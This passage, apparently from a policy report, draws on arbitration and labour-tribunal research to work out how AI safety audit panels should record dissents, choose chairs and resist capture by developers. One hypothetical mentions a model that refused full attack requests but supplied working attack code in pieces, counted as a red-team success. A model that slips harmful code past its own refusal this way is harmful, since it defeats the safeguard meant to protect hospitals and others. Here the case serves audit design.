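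Brower and Rosenberg replied that in 78% of the cases, the two opposing appointees and the chair had agreed without any dissent. By the same method of counting, the dissent rate in 2010 was only 12%. Dissent was far more common in the highest courts of the United States (62%) and Australia (36%). They thought arbitrators' dissents favored the appointing party only because lawyers research candidates before choosing one. A party looks for an arbitrator who shares its outlook, and such an arbitrator will tend to disagree when that party loses.

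Van den Berg answered in 2015 that this did not explain his main finding. Parties to a case do not appoint supreme court judges, so a high dissent rate there raises no question about loyalty to a party. He wrote that a shared outlook might account for some of the dissents in his survey, but hardly all of them. He also thought some dissents were too trivial to justify. In *Salini v. Jordan*, Jordan's appointee wrote separately to say that the investors should pay two-thirds of the tribunal's costs for one stage of the case, instead of half.

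The two sides also disagreed about how dissents affect deliberation. Brower and Rosenberg argued that the prospect of a dissent encourages dialogue and makes the majority deal with the hardest objections. Van den Berg replied that some dissenters wait months before circulating a draft, then publish a different text after the majority has responded to the first. In *Siemens v. Argentina*, the award recorded a unanimous decision, but two weeks later one arbitrator issued a separate opinion disagreeing about costs and the appointment of a damages expert.

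### How to count a dissent

Brower and Rosenberg argued that at least five of the 34 opinions either agreed with the majority or did not help the appointing party. Rogers (2014), in *The Politics of International Investment Arbitrators*, calculated that reclassifying those five would reduce the share of dissents favouring the appointing party from 100% to about 85%.

That figure is correct only if the five count as dissents that did not help the appointing party. If they were not dissents, the total falls to 29, in about 19% of cases, and all 29 favour the appointing party. Under either count, no winning party's appointee dissented.

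Rogers also noticed that van den Berg's article mentions at least seven dissents by arbitrators whom no party had appointed. Including them would raise the dissent rate to about 27% and reduce the share of all dissents by losing parties' appointees to 83%. The higher rate better reflects how often tribunals divide, but the comparison between the two parties' appointees stays the same.

Later studies found exceptions to the pattern. *A question of impartiality* (Gáspár-Szilágyi and Létourneau-Tremblay, 2020) examined 117 dissents by 87 arbitrators and found that the losing party's appointees dissented roughly three times as often as other arbitrators. *Dissenting for career advancement* (Peinhardt and Miller, 2026) looked at each arbitrator's first dissent and found that it favoured the appointing side 70% of the time for investors' appointees and 76% for states' appointees. Peinhardt and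 Miller suggest that differences in sample or coding may explain van den Berg's higher figure.

### What the pattern proves

Van den Berg's 100% could arise even if nominees sometimes voted against their own side. Suppose an investor wins by two votes to one. The investor's nominee can be the dissenter only if that nominee voted for the state and the state's nominee voted for the investor. Both would have to vote against the party that chose them, which will be rare if each leans even moderately towards that party.

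For example, suppose each nominee votes for their own side in 90% of close cases, independently of the other. Both then vote for their own side in 81% of these cases and against it in 1%. In both situations the nominees disagree and the chair decides between them, so the outvoted nominee is the loser's appointee 81 times out of 82. If every outvoted nominee wrote a dissent, the chance that 34 dissents all came from losing parties' appointees would be about two in three. If the nominees voted for their own side only 80% of the time, it would still be about one in eight.

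Van den Berg was therefore too quick to reject a shared outlook as the explanation. His survey is good evidence that nominees lean towards the side that appointed them. Unlike the experiments in the previous section, it cannot show whether they lean that way because each side chooses people who already agree with it or because being appointed by a side influences their judgment. It also does not show that the dissenters were wrong, since a partisan nominee may have the better argument.

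The 22% figure is evidence against the claim that dissent is literally mandatory, since the losing party's appointee usually published no disagreement. But an arbitrator who stays silent may still disagree. Daily Jus' *Exploring Dissenting Opinions in Arbitral Awards* (2026) describes 93 awards by tribunals on which, in almost every case, each party had nominated a member. The tribunals decided 26 of them by majority, and in nine of those 26 nobody wrote a dissent, so counting only written opinions would miss about a third of the split decisions. The count also excludes any concessions that nominees may win during deliberations in return for a unanimous award.

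### Whether dissenting helps an arbitrator's career

A dissent shows future parties which way an arbitrator leans, so it could attract more appointments. The arbitrator could also lose the goodwill of colleagues, who often choose the chair. Peinhardt and Miller tried to measure both effects in a study published in the *Journal of International Economic Law*.

Peinhardt and Miller collected data on investment cases decided by 2022, which gave them 472 arbitrators and 4,472 appointments. The appointments included work as a lawyer or expert witness as well as seats on tribunals. About 14% of cases had a dissent. Most arbitrators never dissented, and 68 did so exactly once. Charles Brower, van den Berg's main critic, had ten dissents, twice as many as anyone else. They considered only each person's first dissent, partly so that such outliers would not dominate the results.

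A statistical model estimated how an arbitrator's chance of holding each role differed after a first dissent. It adjusted for the year, the arbitration rules, the wealth of the arbitrator's country, gender, and any background in government or academia.

| Role in a later case | Change after a first dissent (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrator appointed by the investor | +11 | 1 to 22 |
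| Arbitrator appointed by the state | +28 | 13 to 42 |
| Presiding arbitrator | −17 | −23 to −10 |
| Lawyer for the investor | −10 | −14 to −6 |
| Lawyer for the state | −8 | −14 to −2 |
| Expert witness | −4 | −6 to −1 |

After a dissent, appointments also became more likely to come from the side it had favoured. The chance rose by 19 percentage points when the dissent favoured an investor and by 27 when it favoured a state. Peinhardt and Miller consider this the strongest evidence so far that dissents advertise partisan views, although they stress that it is a correlation.

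The changes in the table add up to zero because the model takes each appointment as given and estimates which role it was for. The study therefore shows that dissenters do a different mix of work, but not that they get more work overall.

Some of the change in that mix may also be unrelated to the dissent. Nobody can dissent before sitting on a tribunal, so appointments after a first dissent tend to come later in a career, when many lawyers move from arguing cases to deciding them. The model adjusts for the calendar year but not for career stage. Career stage is a weaker explanation for the fall in presiding appointments, since chairs are usually experienced. But people whom parties regard as partisan may be unlikely to become chairs whether or not they dissent. Peinhardt and Miller acknowledge that some leanings, such as Brower's towards investors and Brigitte Stern's towards states, were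 probably well known before the first dissent.

The incentive could still influence arbitrators who believed that dissenting in favor of the party that appointed them would win them more appointments. In *Qualified Investment Arbitrators?*, van den Berg observes that only investors appoint certain arbitrators and only states appoint others, and that some of them are "serial dissenters". On an AI panel, an evaluator who defended a developer's safeguards in a well-argued dissent might likewise become an obvious choice for the next developer. Barring evaluators from accepting two nominations in a row from the same kind of stakeholder would weaken this incentive, but it would also shrink an already small pool of experts.

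### Labour tribunals and standing appointments

Gáspár-Szilágyi and Létourneau-Tremblay would remove the incentive by replacing investment tribunals with a standing court, whose judges would have fixed salaries and long, non-renewable terms. Labour tribunals allow a partial test of this idea because many include members from the employers' and workers' sides, but the parties to a dispute do not choose them for that case.

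The Swedish Labour Court usually sits with seven members: three neutral, two from the employers' side and two from the employees' side. The government appoints them for three years, mostly on the proposal of employers' associations and trade unions, and usually extends their terms. The court is publicly funded. The parties to a case have no influence over who sits, and the court excludes anyone with links to either of them.

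These arrangements prevent a party from choosing a sympathetic member for its own case, but members keep strong ties to the organisations that proposed them. Members other than the chairs keep their usual jobs while serving, and those jobs may be with the organisations that proposed them. They may also need the organisation's support to be proposed again.

The court's published account of its caseload lists 400 to 450 new cases and 150 to 160 judgments a year, but not how often the judgments are unanimous. This makes it hard to test the claim that the court's members agree more often than arbitrators do. Individual cases do show that the side members do not always agree.

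The European Court of Human Rights case *AB Kurt Kellermann v. Sweden* (2004) arose after a textile company with about twenty employees refused to sign a union's collective agreement and the union took industrial action. Sweden's Labour Court sided with the union in two rulings in 1998. Both times, the member nominated by the main employers' confederation dissented in the company's favour, although a different person held the seat for each ruling. The other employer-side member, a finance ministry employee who represented the state as an employer, joined the majority both times.

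Two rulings in one dispute are too few to show how often nominees dissent in favour of their own side, but they show that a nominee may do so even when the court is publicly funded and the party did not choose them. They also show that members from the same side can disagree. The company had argued that the employers' and workers' organisations shared an interest in collective agreements and would both be against an outsider. The European Court rejected the complaint by five votes to two, and cited the dissents as a sign that the four members nominated by those organisations had no common interest opposed to the company's.

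In *Langborger v. Sweden* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights held that a tenant had reason to doubt the impartiality of two members of a housing court. He wanted to remove a clause from his lease, and the landlords' and tenants' associations that had nominated those members both had an interest in keeping it. Agreement between the two nominees would have been poor evidence that the decision was fair. A unanimous finding by an AI panel would be just as unconvincing if its members were nominated by a developer and a regulator who both wanted a quick release.

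In British employment tribunals, a judge has traditionally sat with two lay members, one from each side of industry. If they disagree, the majority decides, under the rules described in the Senior President of Tribunals' *ET and EAT panel composition consultation response* (2024). Liability Risk and Insurance's *Employment tribunals should reach unanimous decisions* reports a case in which the lay members outvoted the legally qualified chair and found that an employer had unfairly dismissed someone. The employer-side member presumably voted for the employee. By contrast, an investor's appointee almost never sides against the investor in a published dissent. The Court of Appeal said that unanimity was desirable, especially in cases like the unfair dismissal one.

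But unanimity may come from deference rather than impartiality. Corby and Latreille's *Tripartite adjudication* (2012) argues that the growth of employment law and limits on the use of members' workplace experience have undermined the tribunals' legitimacy. A lay member who leaves difficult legal questions to the judge will rarely dissent, even if they favor one side.

Evidence from France is also limited. IPP's *Employment tribunals* cites research by Desrieux and Espinosa, who found that the trade union membership of judges elected by employees did not influence their tribunals' decisions. The finding is reassuring about differences among these judges, but it does not show whether they vote differently from judges elected by employers.

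Standing appointments and public pay are unlikely to be the main reason some bodies are more unanimous than others. *A Defense of Dissents in Investment Arbitration* (Martinez-Fraga and Samra, 2012) reports that fewer than 10% of US Supreme Court decisions had a dissent for over a century before 1941. Brower and Rosenberg give a recent figure of 62%, yet the justices had salaries and life tenure throughout. The main change was in the court's attitude to public disagreement. The difficulty of the cases also matters. Rogers cites research on the European Court of Human Rights that found dissents in about 13% of all judgments but 42% of those that contributed significantly to its case law.

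Fixed pay and non-renewable terms would remove a panel member's financial reason to please the stakeholder who appointed them. To test whether they do, researchers should compare which side the dissents favour, because the number of dissents depends on too many other things.

### How to record disagreement in an AI audit

Arbitration rules already distinguish between a bare vote and a reasoned dissent. Mosk and Ginsburg (1999), in *Dissenting Opinions in International Arbitration*, quote the rule of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, under which any arbitrator may have a dissenting vote recorded with or without reasons. The US–Mexican General Claims Commission, set up in the 1920s, let a dissenting member explain the grounds for disagreeing and set out the award they thought the commission should have made.

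If the cyber panel from the earlier example votes 2–1 that the safeguards are inadequate and the developer's nominee dissents without giving reasons, readers learn very little, because they would expect that dissent. A vote against a nominee's own side is more informative. If the developer's nominee votes "inadequate" while the other two approve the release, the regulator should take a second look even if the nominee gives no reasons.

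A reasoned dissent can be useful whoever writes it, if others can check it. Suppose the panel agreed beforehand that the safeguards would pass if no more than two out of 200 attempts produced working attack code. The majority counts two successes and approves the release. The affected parties' nominee counts five, and identifies three transcripts in which the model refused the full request but supplied the code in pieces. Anyone with access can read those three transcripts, but they wouldn't know which ones to check if the nominee had written only that the safeguards were "insufficiently robust".

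The dissent should therefore name the test, the threshold and the evidence in dispute, as well as the finding that the dissenter would have made. These details also help to identify who can resolve the disagreement:

| What is in dispute | Example | How to resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | Whether code supplied in pieces counts as a success | Apply the agreed definition and have independent scorers read the transcripts |
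| The test | Whether two days was long enough to imitate a determined attacker | Have another team run a longer test |
| The threshold | Whether two successes in 200 attempts is acceptable for software used in hospitals | Ask the regulator to decide how much risk is acceptable |

Many civil-law countries traditionally did not publish dissents because, as Mosk and Ginsburg explain, lawyers there believed a legal question had a single correct answer, like a scientific one. If a disputed question in a technical audit does have a single answer, that is a reason to publish dissents, because others can use a precise dissent to find it.

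Publishing a detailed dissent could show criminals how to get round the safeguards or reveal the developer's trade secrets. It might also make the finding easier to resist. Peinhardt and Miller cite research suggesting that states may be less likely to comply with split decisions by international human rights courts. A developer that lost 2–1 would quote its nominee's dissent if it challenged the finding. Still, the developer could make the same arguments without the dissent, and hospitals have more to lose if nobody tells them that an evaluator thought the safeguards had failed.

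The panel could produce two versions of a dissent. The regulator would receive the full version, including the transcripts. The public version would give the type of test, the agreed threshold, both counts and a general description of anything withheld. Charnock and colleagues' limits on redaction would work here too. The dissenter should personally be able to state whether the redactions matter, because the majority might not object to a cut that removed the dissenter's best evidence. If the developer publishes its own summary of the audit, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would allow for compliance audits, it should have to include the vote and the dissent.

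Naming a dissenter exposes them to pressure. Peinhardt and Miller note that dissents are common at the International Court of Justice, partly because judges serve renewable terms and so remain accountable to their home states. The European Court of Justice publishes no dissents, which makes it harder for a government to punish a judge for a vote. An AI panel could also hide its members' votes, but then the affected parties would not learn if their own nominee had raised a warning. Publishing the dissent anonymously would offer little protection, because readers would usually guess correctly that the losing side's nominee wrote it.

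A better approach would be to publish names and make dissent less risky for members. Each could serve a single fixed term, with pay set in advance by someone other than the stakeholders. Contracts could bar a developer from withdrawing an evaluator's access to its other models because of a dissent. These protections would be less effective for members who hoped to work for a developer later, so a cooling-off period would still be necessary.

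The panel would also need a timetable, to avoid the surprises that van den Berg described and to stop a member from obstructing the finding by holding back a draft. The dissenter could circulate a draft a week before the panel publishes its finding, and the majority could then correct its report or add a reply. After that, neither side could introduce a new argument without giving the other time to answer. A member who discovered a serious vulnerability after the deadline should report it to the regulator immediately instead of saving it for a dissent.

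## How much the chair decides

On a panel with two opposed nominees and a neutral chair, the nominees' loyalty to the sides that appointed them can make their votes irrelevant. Suppose the developer's nominee always votes that a model's safeguards are adequate, and the affected parties' nominee always votes that they are not. Their votes cancel out, so the chair decides every case and the panel is exactly as accurate as the chair would be alone.

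### What loyalty costs in accuracy

Suppose that each member of the cyber panel who follows the evidence reads it correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. A lone chair who follows the evidence is then right 80% of the time. Three such members deciding by majority are right whenever at least two of them are. All three are right with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. The panel is therefore right 89.6% of the time, so adding two honest nominees cuts the error rate almost in half, from 20% to 10.4%.

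Now suppose each nominee votes for their own side half the time, whatever the evidence, and follows the evidence the other half. If the safeguards are adequate, the developer's nominee votes correctly 90% of the time and the affected parties' nominee 40%. Both are right in 36% of cases. They disagree in 58%, and the chair gets 80% of those right. The panel's accuracy is 0.36 + 0.58 × 0.8, or 82.4%. If the safeguards are inadequate, the nominees' accuracy rates are swapped and the panel's accuracy is the same.

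On average, the panel does better than its chair only when both nominees follow the evidence. If each nominee is loyal half the time, that happens in a quarter of cases, so the benefit of having nominees falls by three quarters, from 9.6 percentage points to 2.4.

The chair's own ability also matters more as the nominees become more loyal:

| How often each nominee votes for their side regardless of the evidence | Cases the chair's vote decides | Panel's accuracy if the chair is right 70% of the time | If 80% | If 90% |
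|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 32% | 86.4% | 89.6% | 92.8% |
| Half the time | 58% | 76.6% | 82.4% | 88.2% |
| Always | 100% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

Replacing a chair who is right 70% of the time with one who is right 90% of the time raises an honest panel's accuracy by about six percentage points and a completely loyal panel's by twenty.

These figures assume that the nominees are equally loyal. If only the developer's nominee is loyal, the panel approves 96% of adequate safeguards but also 36% of inadequate ones, whereas a lone chair would approve only 20% of the inadequate ones. The affected parties would be better off with no nominees than with a fair nominee of their own facing a loyal one from the developer, so each side has a reason to pick a partisan if it expects the other to do so.

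The most important assumption is that the members' errors are independent. Evaluators who rely on the same flawed test will tend to make the same mistake. If the evidence misleads every member in 10% of cases, and their remaining errors are independent, an honest panel's accuracy falls from 89.6% to 86.9%, even though each member is still right 80% of the time. If the members always made the same mistakes, a panel of three would be no more accurate than a single member.

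The model also assumes that the question has a right answer, that the members are equally skilled and that nobody changes anyone else's mind. The last assumption understates the value of loyal nominees, who may find evidence the chair would have missed, as Dewatripont and Tirole's theory of advocates predicts. But to match an honest panel, two completely loyal nominees would have to raise the chair's accuracy from 80% to 89.6% through argument alone.

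### How panels get their chairs

Arbitration institutions use several methods to choose a chair, and each favours a different kind of candidate. In *The Repeat Appointment Factor*, Kapeliuk (2010) studied arbitrators who had sat at least four times at ICSID. Of 33 of their appointments as presiding arbitrator, ICSID made 15, the parties agreed on 9, and the two party-appointed arbitrators made 9.

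When the parties choose the chair, they bargain based on what each expects to happen if they fail to agree, as Gaukrodger (2018) explains in *Appointing Authorities and the Selection of Arbitrators in Investor-State Dispute Settlement*, a consultation paper for the OECD. Neither party has a reason to accept a chair who is much worse for it than the person the appointing authority would probably pick. If an appointing authority for AI audits usually picked former engineers from frontier companies, a developer could reject everyone else and wait for the authority to choose. The authority's habits would therefore also influence which chairs the parties agree on themselves.

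Bargaining also favours candidates neither side can object to. In AI evaluation, that might be somebody with a long record of fairness, or somebody who has never published an opinion on frontier risk. The second would be easier to agree on but might know much less.

When the two nominees choose the chair, candidates need the goodwill of other evaluators. Kapeliuk quotes an arbitrator who told earlier researchers, "You always appoint your friends". A chair may later be a nominee on another tribunal and return the favour. This may help explain why Peinhardt and Miller found that arbitrators were less likely to preside after their first dissent. But nominees have often worked with the candidates and may be better than the parties at judging who is competent.

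An appointing authority can ignore the parties' preferences and choose on merit, but candidates then have a reason to please the authority. Chairing an investment tribunal pays well, with arbitrators earning an average of more than $400,000 per case, which Gaukrodger calls a conservative estimate. The authorities give no reasons for their choices. They also belong to institutions that compete for cases, and many investment treaties let the investor choose between sets of rules that come with different appointing authorities. An AI law should name a single authority, so that a developer can't choose the one it prefers, and the authority's funding shouldn't depend on how many cases it attracts.

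Other methods start with a list of candidates. Since 2009, ICSID's secretary-general has sent the parties a ballot of possible arbitrators, and each party accepts or rejects every name. If no name is acceptable to both, the president of the World Bank, who is ICSID's chairman, appoints the arbitrator. At the World Trade Organization, the secretariat proposes panel members, and the governments in the dispute are supposed to reject them only for "compelling reasons". In practice, the secretariat does not insist on a candidate if a government has a considered objection. The director-general appoints about 63% of panel members because the governments cannot agree.

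Parties may also take turns crossing out names until one is left, or cross out some names and rank the rest, as the Netherlands Arbitration Institute has had them do. Crossing out names favours people neither side objects to, while ranking favours people both sides like. Whoever writes the list has considerable power under all these methods. None of the five institutions that Gaukrodger examined disclosed its lists, but an AI appointing authority could publish its own after each audit.

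### An experiment on choosing from a list

The strike-and-rank method works well if both parties are honest. In its common form, each party crosses out just under half of the names and ranks the rest. The surviving candidate with the best combined ranking gets the job, and a lottery breaks ties. However, de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight showed in *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (2014) that the parties often have a reason to be dishonest.

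Suppose a developer and a group of hospitals each cross out two of five candidates. The developer prefers them in the order A, B, C, D, E. The hospitals prefer B to A but otherwise agree. If both are honest, they cross out D and E, and a lottery decides between A and B. But if the hospitals remain honest, the developer can secure A by crossing out B instead of D. If the hospitals also cross out A instead of D, C becomes chair, although both sides would have preferred either A or B.

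The economists proposed an alternative called shortlisting. One party picks three of the five names, and the other chooses the chair from those three. The first party's best strategy is to find its favourite among the other party's top three and offer that person along with the two candidates the other party likes least. If both parties play well, neither gets a chair from its bottom two, and no other candidate would be preferred by both. The party that goes first has an advantage, so a coin toss can decide the order.

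They tested both methods on 158 students at New York University, of whom 70 used strike-and-rank and 88 used shortlisting. The students played forty rounds with changing partners. Each round had five options, worth between nothing and $1 to each player, and the researchers varied how much the two players' interests conflicted. An outcome counted as bad if another option would have been better for both players, or if one player got one of their two worst options.

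| Players' preferences | Bad outcomes with strike-and-rank | Bad outcomes with shortlisting |
|---|---|---|
| Completely opposed | 27% | 18% |
| Opposed only over the top two options | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed over the top three, with an obvious compromise | 12% | 11% |
| One player's favourite is the other's last choice, but they agree more about the rest | 21% | 10% |

Shortlisting did better in every case, though the difference in the third row could be due to chance. Under strike-and-rank, between 26% and 50% of players were honest, depending on the preferences. Experience made players better at the game when their interests were completely opposed, but it didn't reduce bad outcomes in the other three cases. This matters because the lawyers who choose arbitrators are usually experienced.

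Shortlisting did poorly in the third row because of spite. One option was a natural compromise because both players ranked it second. Some players who went first left it off the shortlist and offered only their own favourite and two options that were bad for everyone. Their partners sometimes retaliated by picking a bad option, even though it cost them money. A developer that offered the hospitals one friendly candidate and two hopeless ones might provoke the same reaction.

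There is some evidence that real parties are strategic too. New Jersey's public employment commission used strike-and-rank between 1985 and 1996. De Clippel and colleagues found 249 instances in which an employer assessed the same two arbitrators in two cases and neither arbitrator was selected in the meantime. The employer reversed its ranking in about a third of them. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because some employers may have changed their minds or wanted different expertise for the second dispute.

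The experiment measured how satisfied the parties were with the outcome, which is a poor guide to a chair's competence. Two sides could happily agree on an evaluator who is pleasant and quick but often wrong. When the nominees are loyal, the chair's competence determines the panel's accuracy, so the appointing authority should test candidates' technical ability before listing them.

Both methods were also designed for two parties. If the developer, the regulator and the affected parties each crossed out two of five names, they could eliminate all five. A list of seven would always leave at least one candidate.

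### What the data show about presiding arbitrators

Judging by Kapeliuk's data, arbitrators rarely split the difference between the parties, though people often expect them to, and expect it particularly of chairs. She looked at 43 published awards in ICSID cases that began after 1993 and ended by September 2009, each decided by a tribunal with at least one of the 26 most frequently appointed arbitrators. The investor received nothing in 26 of the awards and everything it had claimed in three. Only one award gave the investor between 40% and 60% of its claim.

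She then grouped the awards by the role these experienced arbitrators had played:

| Role of the experienced arbitrator | Appointments | Investor received nothing | Investor received part of the claim | Investor received all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presiding (including one sole arbitrator) | 34 | 64.7% | 26.5% | 8.8% |
| Appointed by the investor | 16 | 43.7% | 56.3% | 0% |
| Appointed by the state | 19 | 57.9% | 42.1% | 0% |

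Presiding arbitrators were associated with more extreme outcomes than party-appointed ones. Kapeliuk had expected a chair to seek the middle ground, and suggests that party-appointed arbitrators may favour partial awards because they want to seem fair to both sides.

The data can't really support that explanation. She recorded the tribunal's award, not each member's vote, so a tribunal with an experienced chair and an experienced nominee appears in two rows with the same result. The rows differ because of which tribunals happened to have an experienced arbitrator in each seat. With only 43 awards, a few unusual cases could have produced the pattern. A partial award is also not necessarily a compromise, since an investor may have a strong case but exaggerate its losses.

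The records of individual chairs are more suggestive. One arbitrator chaired three of the cases and awarded the investor nothing each time, which is unremarkable because most investors in the sample received nothing. Another chaired four and awarded the investor 100%, 100%, 53.6% and 77.3% of its claim. That record is harder to attribute to luck, since fewer than a fifth of all awards gave investors 40% or more. The four investors may just have had unusually strong cases, but the record is what one would expect if the choice of chair sometimes decided the outcome.

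### The chair's control over the agenda and the draft

The chair also has influence before anyone votes. *Influence in investor-state dispute settlement* (Cahill-O'Callaghan, Howard and Brekoulakis, 2023) draws on 96 interviews with arbitrators, lawyers and staff of arbitration institutions. It describes a presiding arbitrator who manages the proceedings, tries to build consensus, usually writes the first draft of the award and has the decisive vote if the nominees disagree. Some institutions' rules let the chair decide alone when there is no majority.

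Control of the agenda can change a finding even when everyone votes sincerely. Suppose the cyber panel agrees that the safeguards are adequate only if the model refuses requests for attacks reliably enough and the developer's monitoring catches enough abuse. The members see the evidence as follows:

| Member | Refusals good enough? | Monitoring good enough? | Safeguards adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|
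| Developer's nominee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Affected parties' nominee | No | Yes | No |
| Chair | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on the overall question, it finds the safeguards inadequate by two votes to one. If it votes on each part separately, both parts pass by two votes to one, and the safeguards appear adequate. A chair who could choose the procedure after hearing everyone's views could therefore choose the result. To prevent this, the panel's rules should set the voting procedure before testing begins. A vote on the overall question would be safer in this example, because two of the three members think the safeguards have a serious flaw.

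A chair who writes the first draft influences what readers notice. "The safeguards blocked 97% of attacks" and "six of 200 attacks produced working code" can describe the same test, but a hospital would probably find the second more alarming. The nominees can ask for changes, though they may not have time to contest every sentence. An AI audit panel could reduce the chair's advantage by agreeing on a template that requires the raw counts, and by having the nominees draft the sections on the evidence for and against the safeguards.

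The chair's importance influences whom parties nominate. Lawyers told Cahill-O'Callaghan and colleagues that they look for a nominee with "clout", meaning somebody the chair will listen to. Gaukrodger suggests that a party may choose someone whose background resembles the likely chair's. If an appointing authority for AI audits always chose machine-learning researchers as chairs, hospitals might feel obliged to nominate one too, even if they would learn more from a specialist in hospital security.

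Arbitrators who had taken part in deliberations, however, said that influence depended not only on status but also on preparation, intelligence and the ability to get on with people. One thought that parties who could watch the deliberations would care less about status and more about skill, including how well an arbitrator knew the file. These arbitrators have an interest in making their profession sound like a meritocracy. Still, a nominee who has read all 200 transcripts could plausibly influence a chair who has read only twenty.

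### Combining numerical estimates

A panel may also have to estimate a number, such as the probability that criminals will get round the safeguards within a year. Suppose the developer's nominee says 1%, the chair 4% and the affected parties' nominee 20%. The mean is 8.3%, and the median, or middle estimate, is the chair's 4%. If the regulator allows release only when the risk is below 5%, the model passes if the panel uses the median but fails if it uses the mean.

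Using the mean encourages exaggeration and, when risks are small, gives an advantage to whoever wants a high number. If the affected parties' nominee raises the last estimate from 20% to 60%, the mean rises to 21.7%, while the median remains 4%. The developer's nominee can do much less to lower the mean, because cutting an estimate from 1% to zero reduces it by only a third of a percentage point.

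A geometric mean, the cube root of the three estimates' product, has the opposite problem. It is 4.3% for the original estimates and rises only to 6.2% if the highest becomes 60%, but it falls to about 0.4% if the developer's nominee says 0.001% instead of 1%.

When the panel takes the median, a nominee on either side of the chair gains nothing by exaggerating. The affected parties' nominee can change the result only by going below the chair's 4%, which would lower the result when the nominee wants to raise it. The drawback is that the chair's estimate becomes the panel's whenever it lies between the other two, just as the chair's vote decides the outcome when the nominees are loyal to the sides that appointed them.

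The median can also hide important information. The nominee who raised the estimate to 60% might have done so after finding a serious vulnerability, but if the chair is not persuaded, the median doesn't change. The panel should therefore use the median for any pass mark but publish all three estimates with reasons, so that the regulator can investigate the disagreement. It should also choose the formula before anyone gives an estimate, or the members will argue for whichever one produces the result they want.

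### Panels without a neutral chair

A three-nominee panel has no neutral chair, so if the developer's nominee always votes to approve the safeguards and the affected parties' nominee always votes against them, the regulator's nominee decides every case. When the panel uses a median, the regulator's nominee is also likely to give the middle estimate, which becomes the panel's result.

That member has a chair's power but wasn't selected the way a chair is. The other two stakeholders don't have to agree to the regulator's choice and can't cross the name off a list. Suppose the government wants the model released, and its nominee votes to approve half the time regardless of the evidence and reads the evidence correctly in 80% of the remaining cases. If the other two votes cancel out, the panel would approve 60% of inadequate safeguards, three times as many as it would with a neutral chair of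 the same ability. A regulator captured by the industry could nominate somebody even more biased toward approval.

The regulator could instead offer several qualified names and let the developer and the affected parties each cross some out. This would make the deciding member more acceptable to both, but the regulator would lose its free choice, and the panel would come close to having a neutral chair. If the regulator insists on a free choice, a neutral-chair panel without a regulator's nominee would be safer.

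## Can one interest capture the panel?

A developer that nominates one member of a three-member panel needs only one more vote to win. To capture the panel, meaning to control its findings over the long run, the developer would have to get that second vote in audit after audit. This could happen if the developer knew the available evaluators much better than the affected parties did, if most evaluators already shared its outlook, if another member had a financial tie to it, or if the regulator wanted the same result.

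### Repeat players

A frontier developer would nominate an evaluator for every major model and could keep notes on how each evaluator voted, while a hospital association might nominate someone once in a decade. Lawyers call a participant like the developer a repeat player. Sports federations seem to benefit from being repeat players at the Court of Arbitration for Sport, but the best evidence of how much this helps comes from disputes between American investors and their stockbrokers.

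Almost every brokerage contract requires customers to take complaints to arbitration run by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, analysed 4,699 of these disputes from 1998 to 2019. FINRA uses a version of the strike-and-rank method. Under the rules it adopted in 2007, a computer drew ten names at random for each seat, and each side could cross out up to four.

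The economists estimated how generous each arbitrator was compared with others who heard similar cases in the same place and period. An arbitrator who was one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

For 536 cases, the data also include the random lists, so the arbitrators who were selected can be compared with those who weren't. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be selected than those who gave above-average ones. Differences between cases can't easily explain this gap, because the comparison is between names on the same list. If both sides were equally well informed, each would cross out the other's favourites, and being friendly to brokers would not help an arbitrator's chances.

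Brokerage firms' advantage in selecting arbitrators probably comes from better information. The firms reportedly keep private "strike lists" of arbitrators to avoid. Customers who hired lawyers specialising in these disputes got arbitrators whose awards were about eight points higher than those of arbitrators who heard self-represented customers. Each side could strike as many names as it liked until FINRA imposed a limit in 2007, after which the firms' advantage fell by more than half.

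Repeat players may also influence people they never select. FINRA's arbitrators are paid only when they get a case. If firms can tell who is lenient and customers can't, every arbitrator has a reason to be slightly more lenient than the others, and the whole roster drifts towards the industry. Even a well-informed customer can't avoid this drift. Comparing arbitrators can't reveal it, so Egan and colleagues estimated it with a model of how arbitrators trade off fees against their own sense of fairness. In the model, selecting arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award by $60,000. About 60% of that increase comes from removing the firms' advantage in striking names, and 40% from removing the drift. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, so they are less certain than the finding about who gets selected.

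The model also suggests that some obvious reforms would backfire. Doubling arbitrators' pay would reduce the average award by $45,000, because arbitrators would gain more from being selected and so be more tempted to be lenient toward the firms. Giving each side more strikes would also help the firms.

On an AI panel, the developer could not cross out the affected parties' nominee, which removes some of a broker's advantage. But hospitals might still nominate someone the developer knows to be lenient. The roster could also become more lenient over time. If a different group nominated for the affected parties each time, evaluators known for rigour would have no regular client, while those known for leniency could expect steady work from developers.

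The best remedy is to make the affected parties a repeat player too. A standing office could nominate evaluators for them in every audit, keep records on evaluators and employ specialists to interpret them. Egan and colleagues note that when both sides are well informed, as in disputes between employers and unions, competition between arbitrators makes outcomes less biased. They also suggest that arbitrators' pay should depend less on whether they are selected. An AI scheme could pay every evaluator on its roster a flat retainer, with a smaller fee for each audit.

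### A small pool of evaluators

Even a well-informed nominator can choose only from the available evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues write that this pool is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies. Drawing on work by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, they warn that evaluators and company staff share social networks and ideas about AI risk, which could produce an ideological "monoculture".

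At least one evaluator, METR, already has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get employee-like access and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists METR and Apollo Research among the four assessors with which OpenAI signed agreements in November.

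*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces further connections within the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. For example, the chief executive of one organisation, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later ran a philanthropic fund's AI programme. Bak-Coleman argues that much of the field grew on money from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded a lot of research on AI risk.

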